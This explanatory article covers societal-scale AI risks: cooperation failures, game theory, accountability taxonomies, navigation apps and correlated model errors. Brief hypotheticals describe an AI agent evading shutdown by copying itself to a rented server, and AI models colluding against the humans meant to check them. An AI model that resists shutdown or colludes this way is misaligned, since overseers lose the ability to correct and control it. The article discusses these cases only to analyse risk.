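# Societal-scale risks from AI: cooperation failures and delegated decisions

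## What are societal-scale risks and cooperation failures?

Societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are risks of harm to a society as a whole, rather than to one user or firm. Such harm could come from a criminal with a powerful tool or a machine that no longer obeys anybody, which are the cases people tend to picture. It could also arise while every system works as its makers intended and every user is content with it, because very many people take advice from AI, or let it act for them, and their separate choices combine badly. This result is a cooperation failure, an outcome that leaves the parties worse off than another they could have reached together.

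*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an imagined assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves one user very well but causes problems when everyone has the assistant. Suppose the town has 20 restaurants with 10 tables each, and 100 parties want to eat out on Friday. There are two tables for every party, but the first ten assistants reserve all 200, and the other 90 parties find the town full. By the time the cancellations come in, many of those 90 have eaten at home and the restaurants have empty tables. Before long, all the restaurants ask for a deposit.

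No assistant made a mistake. Each did the best it could for its *principal*, the person or organisation that an adviser or delegate works for. If only one user had told their assistant to hold a single table, that user would have had less choice, and the town's tables would have filled up anyway. Hammond and colleagues call the case very low-stakes, but it matters because the same structure can recur where the stakes are much higher.

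### How large is "societal-scale"?

In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of these risks, the Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) distinguish harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, and call the latter "societal-scale". They found a similar distinction in the first draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework separates harm to individuals, harm to society, and harm to a large system, such as finance or the global supply chain.

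Critch and Russell also count harm to individuals and groups once it is sufficiently widespread, which broadens the term considerably. They compare such harm to lead in food. The lead in one meal is too little for anyone to notice, but over years it can damage the mental health of a population, and institutions that depend on mentally healthy people may then break down. They set no threshold for "sufficiently widespread", so the lower edge of the term is vague, though ninety spoiled Fridays in one town fall short of it on any reading.

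The phrase had reached the newspapers about two weeks before their paper. In the one-sentence appeal that accompanied the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and many others asked the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories explained the phrase only through those examples, which sit at the far end of the range. They did not tie it to one cause either. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "numerous pathways" to such risks and put AI-designed bioweapons on his list, which is plain misuse. The term measures the size of a harm and leaves its origin open. (Critch and Russell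 sort origins separately, into six types according to who is accountable.)

The European Union's AI Act has a neighbouring term, "systemic risk", which is narrower in a way that matters for cooperation failures. Under *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models.
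- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the line of firms that build products on a model and pass them on.

The two definitions roughly agree on the size of the harm but differ on its source. Critch and Russell's definition covers harm from any AI technology. If the booking assistants handled clinic appointments across a whole country, the harm would be societal-scale even if they ran on a cheap model several generations old. The same harm would be hard to call systemic under the Act, because it does not depend on capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

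The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which guides developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) in complying with the Act, has a similar emphasis. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It lists collusion, mis-coordination and conflict with other AI systems separately, as model tendencies that might *give rise* to a risk. The Code does not exclude cooperation failures, though, because developers who sign it must also look for other risks to society as a whole, such as risks to economic security. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph in the Act, also mentions the effects of interaction and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity. A regulator could probably apply that wording to a large failure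 among frontier models, but less easily to a failure among cheap ones.

Bankers use "systemic risk" differently, to mean the collapse of a whole financial system through interconnected failures. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopt the Act's definition and note that it departs from this older usage. They reviewed 86 academic documents and found that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. They did not judge whether the claims in the literature are plausible, so their findings show how researchers think about these risks and are only indirect evidence about the risks themselves.

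### Two games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, each player's options, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how good each outcome is for them. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players, A and B, each either cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
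|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such an option *dominant*. B faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

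Mutual defection is also stable, because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. An outcome from which nobody gains by moving alone is called a *Nash equilibrium*. Promises do not change this, since A's best reply is to defect even if A believes B's promise to cooperate. Changing the payoffs would help. A fine of 3 for every defection turns the 5 into 2 and the 1 into −2, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

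The only cooperation failure in this grid is the cell where both get 1, because both would prefer the cell where each gets 3. An outcome of 5 for A and 0 for B is lopsided and perhaps outrageous, but it isn't a cooperation failure because no other cell is better for both of them. Economists say such outcomes are on the *Pareto frontier*, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

The same logic applies to a hundred players or a hundred million. The booked-out town is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. *Collective Action Problems*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, argues that reliable individual AI systems are not enough, because agents who each act rationally can together produce a result that none of them wants.

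Economists use two more concepts to describe such problems. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it, as when a diner reserves twenty tables and pays nothing for the nineteen he keeps from others. A *public good*, such as clean air, is available to everyone whether or not they helped provide it, so each person is tempted to leave that to others.

A *coordination game* goes wrong only when the players don't know what each other will do. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each has to keep left or keep right. Each gets 3 if they follow the same rule and 0 if they do not. Both ways of matching are good outcomes, and they are stable because neither driver gains by switching alone. The drivers can solve their problem by talking. "I am keeping left" is worth believing, because the speaker gains nothing by lying and the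 listener gains nothing by ignoring it. By contrast, the players in a prisoner's dilemma can know everything about each other and still end up with 1 each.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents (systems that pursue goals with some independence) by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

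*Miscoordination* is failure to act together despite shared goals. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, extra training on different traffic rules. One learned the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model viewed traffic scenes and described them to both copies. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), even though each had learned a sound rule. Copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules, these results don't indicate how often such failures would happen on real roads. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except where decisions must be made in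 a split second or communication requires too many resources.

Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* to mean a failure to cooperate because goals differ, which covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier among parties whose interests partly diverge. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also a depleted fishery and the town with no free tables, where nobody wishes anyone harm. Greater capability doesn't solve the problem by itself, since a better booking assistant just reserves the tables sooner. But they point out that AI might also help by searching a wider range of settlements than human negotiators do, monitoring agreements, or mediating.

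*Collusion* is cooperation among some parties that harms others. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding by Assad and co-workers that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and consider it strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. A program that learns from its own results can learn that high prices are profitable, even if nobody instructs it to collude.

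Collusion counts as a failure, even though the sellers cooperate, because it harms buyers. In a prisoner's dilemma between two petrol stations, "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting the other. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, which looks like a success only because the payoffs leave out the motorists. Everyone except the sellers prefers the outcome in which both stations defect and get 1 each. Collusion also causes a loss to buyers and sellers taken together, because motorists who would pay more than the petrol costs to supply, but less than the inflated price, don't buy it, and both sides miss a trade that would have benefited them.

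The same reasoning applies when no money is involved. Several proposals for safer AI rely on one model to check another's work, and these checks would fail if the two models cooperated against their human overseers.

### Advisers and delegates

AI can enter any of these games as an adviser or a delegate. An *AI adviser* recommends an action and leaves the decision to its principal. An *AI delegate* decides and acts for its principal without approval of each step. Article 3 of the EU AI Act similarly lists recommendations and decisions as separate outputs of an AI system. Both roles already exist. Hammond and colleagues mention AI agents that trade million-dollar assets and others that recommend actions to commanders in battle.

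An adviser and a delegate differ in who decides, not in how sophisticated the system is. The same model can suggest three restaurants to one user and book tables at all twenty for another. When the system only advises, a person still decides whether to act, and may ignore the suggestion or feel embarrassed about taking too many tables. A delegate has such restraint only if it is in the instructions or built into the system.

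An AI that is officially an adviser is in practice a delegate if someone approves fifty of its recommendations an hour without reading them. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which AI moves from adviser to delegate across an economy. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions, and many managers then let it manage their staff directly. Companies closer to full automation finish work and make deals faster, so firms that insist on keeping people in the process fall behind on price. Eventually, almost every company has either automated fully or closed.

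## How do these risks differ from misuse and loss of control?

*Misuse* is harm that someone causes by using AI for a harmful purpose, such as a fraudster who imitates a relative's voice. *Loss of control* occurs when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The town where assistants booked every table fits neither definition, because no diner meant any harm and every assistant followed its instructions.

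Many researchers used to sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, which left no obvious place for a case like the empty tables. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour by a machine learning system, for example one with a badly specified objective. Loss of control is an accident of the worst kind under that definition.

### The last step in a causal chain

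Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people who view AI risks in terms of misuse or accidents tend to focus only on the last step in a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. Policies then target the same step, through ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer, and its earlier steps offer more opportunities to intervene.

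Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's armies depended on railways with interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. A government that feared attack could not risk mobilising late, and its neighbours could not tell whether it was preparing to defend itself or to invade. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how a technology could cause harm in this way but doesn't establish that the railways did.

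Zwetsloot and Dafoe then propose asking whether the risk would remain if one actor had behaved differently. A misuse risk shrinks if the malicious person loses the motive or the means, and an accident risk shrinks if the engineer is more patient, competent or cautious. In many situations, though, the risk stays about the same whichever single actor changes. On the railway interpretation, a government that chose to wait in 1914 would not have changed its neighbours' schedules and would have left its own army unprepared. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

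*Structural risk* comes from the incentives and environment in which people act, and changing one actor would barely reduce it. AI could raise such a risk without being involved in the harm. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis. The war that followed might involve no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

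### Who is accountable?

Critch and Russell's taxonomy is based on accountability instead. They borrow *fault tree analysis* from safety engineers, a method that starts with the failure to be avoided and splits it by yes-or-no questions until the branches cover every possibility. They start with societal-scale harm from AI and ask up to five questions about the people who created the technology. Each "yes" leads to the next question.

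| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
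| Are they mainly state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation (if yes, Type 6: state weaponisation) |

Every societal-scale harm from AI fits somewhere in this tree. Critch and Russell admit that a taxonomy can cover every harm without being useful, for example by sorting harms according to whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

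The opening question is unusual because it does not assume that a system's creators share one intention. Critch and Russell object that an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which also separated intention from mistake, did assume this. Several firms building systems for different purposes may have no common intention. Critch and Russell therefore describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge, in case the other five types miss something. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies together caused US share prices to plunge within minutes.

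They also tell a fictional story about a free algorithm that predicts whether someone will be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests raise those people's predicted risk further. If one employer stopped using it, the others would keep the cycle going.

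Harm can be bigger than expected even when a single team is accountable. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a chatbot that helps people with stress does well in a trial, then becomes so popular that whole groups of friends take the same advice and leave their jobs or colleges together. A harm is worse than expected if the creators foresaw a large effect but thought it would be good. As an example, they imagine software that mediates between governments and learns from how much its users engage with it. The officials involved are relieved when it settles small disputes, but the agreements grow so complicated that the governments can't manage foreign affairs without it. Trade slowly declines, wars become more frequent, and no country can negotiate its way out alone.

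Wilful indifference begins when the creators know about the harm and carry on, though only the two weaponisation types require anybody to want it. In Critch and Russell's example, a company learns from automated tests that it gains users when its users create problems for one another that only its products can solve. Some employees object, but outside auditors can't make sense of the system and find no fault.

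Cooperation failures therefore fall mainly under diffusion of responsibility, "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected", where people neither want the result nor see it coming. The fit is loose, though, because the same harm can come under different categories. If five rival firms sell booking assistants, the empty restaurants come under diffusion of responsibility. If one firm built the assistant as a minor convenience, they come under "bigger than expected", and if it had hoped to transform the restaurant trade, they come under "worse than expected". If the firm then reads a year of complaints from restaurants and changes nothing, the category becomes wilful indifference, even though the restaurants are empty for the same reason. The tree is a good guide to who should answer for a harm, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent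 Systems* (2026), a survey that lists the tree among the main taxonomies, summarises its sources of risk as intentional misuse, unintended interactions and misalignment, which comes closer to a list of mechanisms.

### Three cases

The one-actor test does better at this, at least in simple cases. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for ten thousand letters that trick pensioners out of their savings. If he had stayed honest, those pensioners would still have their money. The chatbot's maker might also have stopped him by blocking such requests. Changing one actor removes the harm, so this is misuse. (The tree handles him awkwardly, because its questions are about the AI's creators and he created nothing. Critch and Russell presumably mean to include him under criminal weaponisation, since they mention a delivery-drone algorithm that someone repurposes to carry explosives.)

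Next, suppose a company's AI agent finds out that engineers will shut it down at midnight, copies itself to a rented server and keeps working. Again one actor could have prevented the harm, since the company could have trained the agent better or kept it off the open internet. This is loss of control because this time nobody wanted the harm and the agent is out of reach. In the tree, it would usually be "worse than expected" if it did enough damage, so that type contains more than cooperation failures.

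Finally, suppose a million people each have an AI delegate that negotiates their disputes with landlords, insurers and neighbours. The other side offers more once there is a lawsuit, so every delegate files one and bargains while it waits. The courts can hear 50,000 cases a year, so the queue is 20 years long. Lawsuits that far from a hearing put no pressure on the other side, so offers fall back to their earlier level, and people who need a judge can't get one. If one user tells their delegate not to file, the queue becomes about ten minutes shorter and that user loses their place in it. There is no misuse or loss of control, since every delegate is loyal and its user can switch it off at any time, but no single user can remove the risk by changing their mind.

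The test doesn't always give a clear answer, because the result depends on what counts as "one actor" and what counts as "the risk". Arresting one criminal stops that person's letters, but if AI has made fraud almost free, someone else will soon send more, and the overall risk of fraud hardly changes. Similarly, stopping one escaped agent does little to reduce the overall risk if five companies are racing to release agents and all of them skip the same safety test.

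The million negotiators raise the opposite difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind safety plan that Dafoe co-wrote, gives a more detailed version of the test. It counts a harm as structural if the harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. If all the delegates run on a single company's model, they are arguably one system, and the company could clear the queue by changing one setting. The harm would then look like that company's mistake. But if a rival offered delegates that still filed lawsuits, customers would have a reason to switch, and the harm would be structural again.

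### Is the category really distinct?

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thinks the old division of AI risks into accidents and misuse is harmful. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wrote that most of the existential risk from AI ("x-risk") is structural, as with climate change. In his view, "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would selfishly accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit, and neither word describes them. He later clarified that he objected mainly to treating the two words as the only options.

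Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind plan, disagreed about where the blame falls. He replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounded to him as though no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point and accepted the rhetorical case against his wording. But he worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. These positions are compatible, because a manager who gives in to pressure from competitors can be to blame even though replacing that manager may not remove the pressure.

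In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended part of the old division. He wanted to keep the distinction between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does things they never wanted, partly because newcomers tend to assume that every warning about AI is about bad people. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. In his counterexample, two countries at war each tell a very capable AI to win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Both AIs pursued the goals their generals gave them, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. Hammond and colleagues would class this as conflict. The example shows a gap in the old division, but because it is hypothetical, it can't show how often real events would fall into that gap.

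*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post by Sam Clarke (then at the Centre for the Governance of AI) and Jess Whittlestone, takes a more cautious view. It treats structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but they warn that it would have vague boundaries and overlap with misuse and accidents.

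A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows the overlap. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that overly sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash looks like an accident because one engineer who refused to switch off the brake might have saved the victim. But the pressure would have remained, and it might have led to a different shortcut.

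Clarke later became more doubtful about sorting risks at all. In the discussion under the post, Clarke wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of these.

### A class of events or a kind of cause

The disagreement leaves two ways to understand these risks. They could be a class of events separate from misuse and loss of control, or a separate kind of cause that can produce harm without either but can also contribute to both.

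In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that what they call sociopolitical risks are a distinct class. These are threats to a society's ability to work out its own interests and act on them through accountable institutions. They contrast one toxic output, which a developer can fix in the model, with a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions that overwhelm a government agency. They claim the second problem would persist even if every model served its user faithfully and had good values.

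The contrast is convincing, but some of the paper's examples fall outside the class. The paper opens with robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire in 2024, which is plainly misuse. In its example of a flooded agency, the thousands of comments come from a single citizen, who could have chosen not to generate them. In these cases, as with the million negotiators, producing messages now takes almost no effort, while checking and answering them is still slow. This imbalance is a structural cause, and it also makes misuse more damaging.

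The same kind of cause can lead to loss of control. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind three historical technological disasters. It argues that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because the drift happens through those same procedures. Three disasters are a small sample, and a study that starts from failures can't show how many organisations with similar habits avoided them. Competition can also lead to loss of control even if no AI escapes. In some scenarios of *gradual disempowerment*, competent and well-meaning people hand over more and more decisions to AI because they can't otherwise keep up, until they have little influence left. This is a loss of control with a structural cause, so a scheme that allows only one label would leave out either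 the outcome or the cause.

The second reading also has a weakness. Nearly everything people do is a response to incentives, so a term that applies to every risk may not be informative about any of them. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) comes close to this problem by calling structural risks a distinct category while also saying that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. The one-actor test helps by making the label a matter of degree. One can ask how much of a risk would remain if the criminal, the careless company or the disobedient agent behaved well. Much of it might remain in a race between companies, and nearly all of it would remain in the court queue.

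On balance, the second reading fits the cases better. It covers the Uber crash and the robocalls, which are hard to place under the first, as well as events like the court queue, which incentives alone produce. Recent official and industry taxonomies also avoid claiming sharp boundaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread deployment, and notes that a risk may fall into more than one category. Shah and colleagues list misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, grouped by the kind of remedy that might work, and explicitly deny that the list is a categorisation.

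Whether structural risks are a separate class of events or a kind of cause affects who has to act. Shah and colleagues leave them out of their plan because each tends to need its own solution, and many require new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. If structural risks were a separate class of events, the developer could leave them to others and work on preventing misuse and misalignment. But if they are a kind of cause, they can undermine that work, since a company that fears losing a race may cut short the tests its plan depends on. Shah and colleagues partly accept this, and call for wider agreement on safety standards so that competitive pressure doesn't lead to a race to the bottom.

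## How can advice that is good for each user be bad for all of them?

OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figure, citing Bloomberg, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), along with earlier OpenAI counts, including 100 million in November 2023. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 gives both numbers in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* and warns against comparing monthly counts with OpenAI's weekly one. These are all the companies' own figures, and they cover every kind of use, including homework and computer code.

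Surveys say more about advice. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support. Good Morning America reported from the same survey that 20% used them for medical advice and another 20% for diet and fitness. (The programme describes these as shares of chatbot users, but Pew's own wording points to shares of all adults.)

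Very few products give this advice. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* finds that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, and no other chatbot on the list reaches 10%. A forum post, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, describes the change as a handful of models replacing many different consultants.

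Often this does no harm. A million people can follow the same recipe for boiled eggs and nobody is worse off. Roads are different.

### Crowding

Every morning, 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb into the city. The highway always takes 60 minutes. The side road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so it takes 6 minutes with 100 drivers and 30 minutes with 500.

| Drivers on the side road | Side road (minutes) | Highway (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
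|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 60 |
| 250 | 15 | 60 | 48.75 |
| 500 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 750 | 45 | 60 | 48.75 |
| 1,000 | 60 | – | 60 |

The average trip is shortest, at 45 minutes, when 500 drivers take each road. The side road then takes half as long as the highway, so if every driver has an app that correctly names their own fastest route, it will send another driver to the side road, and then another. The advice stays correct until the last driver, who needs 60 minutes either way. All 1,000 end up on the side road, and the average is 60 minutes, the same as it would be without the side road.

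The app gave each driver accurate advice, but its calculation leaves out an externality, the delay each driver causes the others. A driver who joins 700 others on the side road arrives in about 42 minutes and saves 18, but he also slows each of the 700 by 3.6 seconds, a total of 42 minutes. His saving and the delay he causes are equal at 500 drivers, which is why that split is best.

An adviser could restore the 45-minute average only by sending 500 drivers down the highway while the side road takes half as long. It would have to mislead those drivers or persuade them to accept the slower route. They would be no worse off than in the jam, which also takes 60 minutes, and if everyone took turns, everyone would average 45. But on each highway day, a driver could save half an hour by taking the side road instead, and a rival app that recommended the side road would win customers.

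A small app has even less reason to try. If it has 100 of the 1,000 drivers and moves them all to the highway, they still need 60 minutes, while the 900 drivers who use other apps now need only 54.

Researchers have published numbers very similar to these. In *A paradox of traffic and extra cars in a city*, a million commuters choose between public transport, which takes 60 minutes, and driving, which takes 5 minutes on empty roads and up to 55 more in traffic. Everybody drives, so every trip takes 60 minutes. If half of them took public transport, the average would be about 46 minutes.

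Real cities lose much less than this. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, used mobile-phone records to model the morning rush in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. They compared traffic in which all drivers take their own fastest route with traffic that minimises total travel time. Selfish routing caused 15–30% of the minutes lost to congestion, or roughly one to three minutes per commute. When total travel time was minimised, more drivers gained time than lost it. Drivers could get a large part of the benefit by giving even a modest weight to other people's time.

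Drivers chose routes selfishly before they had apps, so that result does not show that apps make traffic worse. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, came closer to testing whether they do. They simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using real recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox, and raised the share of drivers who followed a navigation service from zero to 100%. In heavy traffic at full adoption, drivers collectively used 4–14% fewer road segments than without the services.

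Carbon dioxide emissions, which rise with congestion, fell while few drivers followed the recommendations. As more drivers followed them, four of the six services in Rome eventually pushed emissions above the level without any app, by up to 9%. In Milan, emissions under Google Maps and TomTom kept falling and ended 19–22% lower. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest the cities differ because the services send Rome's drivers to major roads that are already busy, while Milan's major roads have room for more traffic. They did not report travel times, so emissions serve here as a proxy for delay.

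Mixing competing apps made little difference in these simulations, probably because their routes overlapped by 76% on average. TomTom's eco-routing also tries to save fuel on each trip, but it followed the same pattern as the other services.

In other models, navigation apps also make traffic worse. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) links wider use of the apps to a state in which only some of the traffic gets through and the rest queues at the start. *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (Route Fifty, 2018) describes a simulation by the Berkeley engineer Alexandre Bayen in which an accident blocked a freeway. When 20% of drivers had apps, so many left for the side streets that the off-ramps jammed and the freeway slowed.

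However, Arora and colleagues (2021) simulated Salt Lake City traffic for Google and found that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quiet and crowding mattered least.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on real roads, reported in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). For six months in ten US cities, Google Maps switched from day to day between its usual routing and a version that steered drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city and onto other routes that took about as long. Fewer than 2% of trips changed, yet speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. This is a company's account of its own product, but it agrees with the theory that routing each driver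 separately leaves some avoidable congestion. Whether apps cause more congestion than they relieve is still unclear, and the answer probably differs between cities.

### Correlated errors

The driving app was right about every driver. Advisers also make mistakes, and then it matters whether they make them about everyone at once.

Suppose 100 hospitals each decide which drug to stock for the winter. On their own, they choose wrongly 10% of the time, each for its own reasons. An AI adviser would cut this to 5%, so every hospital has a good reason to use one. But if they all rely on the same or similar models, they will have *correlated errors*, mistakes that many decision-makers make together.

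Let *N* be the number of decisions, *p* the chance that each is wrong, and *r* the correlation between any two errors. If *r* is 0, one hospital's mistake says nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, all hospitals are right or wrong together. The average number of errors is *Np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

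Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each pair of decisions adds 2*rp*(1 − *p*). There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so when *N* is large, the pairs can contribute most of the variance even if the correlation *r* is weak.

Without the adviser, *p* is 0.10 and *r* is 0. The hospitals make 10 errors on average, with a variance of 9 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3. They would make 20 or more errors about once in 500 winters. With the adviser, suppose *p* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.5. The average falls to 5, but the variance rises to about 240 (4.75 × 50.5) and the standard deviation to about 15.5. Most winters go better than before, but a few go much worse.

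The formula doesn't determine how often bad winters occur or how many hospitals choose wrongly in them. All 100 hospitals might choose wrongly in one winter out of 40, about five in half of the winters, and none in the others. Or about half the hospitals might choose wrongly in one winter out of ten, and none in the other nine. Both patterns have almost exactly the same average, correlation and standard deviation, but only the first ever leaves the whole country with the wrong drug.

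If the harm from each error adds up, the adviser is still an improvement, because five errors are better than ten. Correlation becomes a problem when the damage grows faster than the number of errors. For example, ten hospitals with the wrong drug can borrow the right one from the other 90, but not if all 100 have the wrong drug.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Competition may not solve this, because hospitals that choose advisers from different companies could still get the same wrong advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked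 among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found even more agreement on a narrower subject. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For almost every question, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a user who trusted the majority would have been right only 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for one who asked the best model alone.

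Some of this agreement is due to the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that raw agreement depends on how tempting each wrong answer is, and that models with little else in common can choose the same wrong answer when it is very tempting. People presumably can too.

The percentages above are also not values of *r*, because they leave out every question that either model got right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a preprint from the company Kaikaku, reports correlations between errors that do fit the formula. Among 15 recent models from nine developers, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The 0.5 in the hospital example is therefore somewhat high for models from different companies, but using 0.38 would only lower the standard deviation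 from 15.5 to about 13.5.

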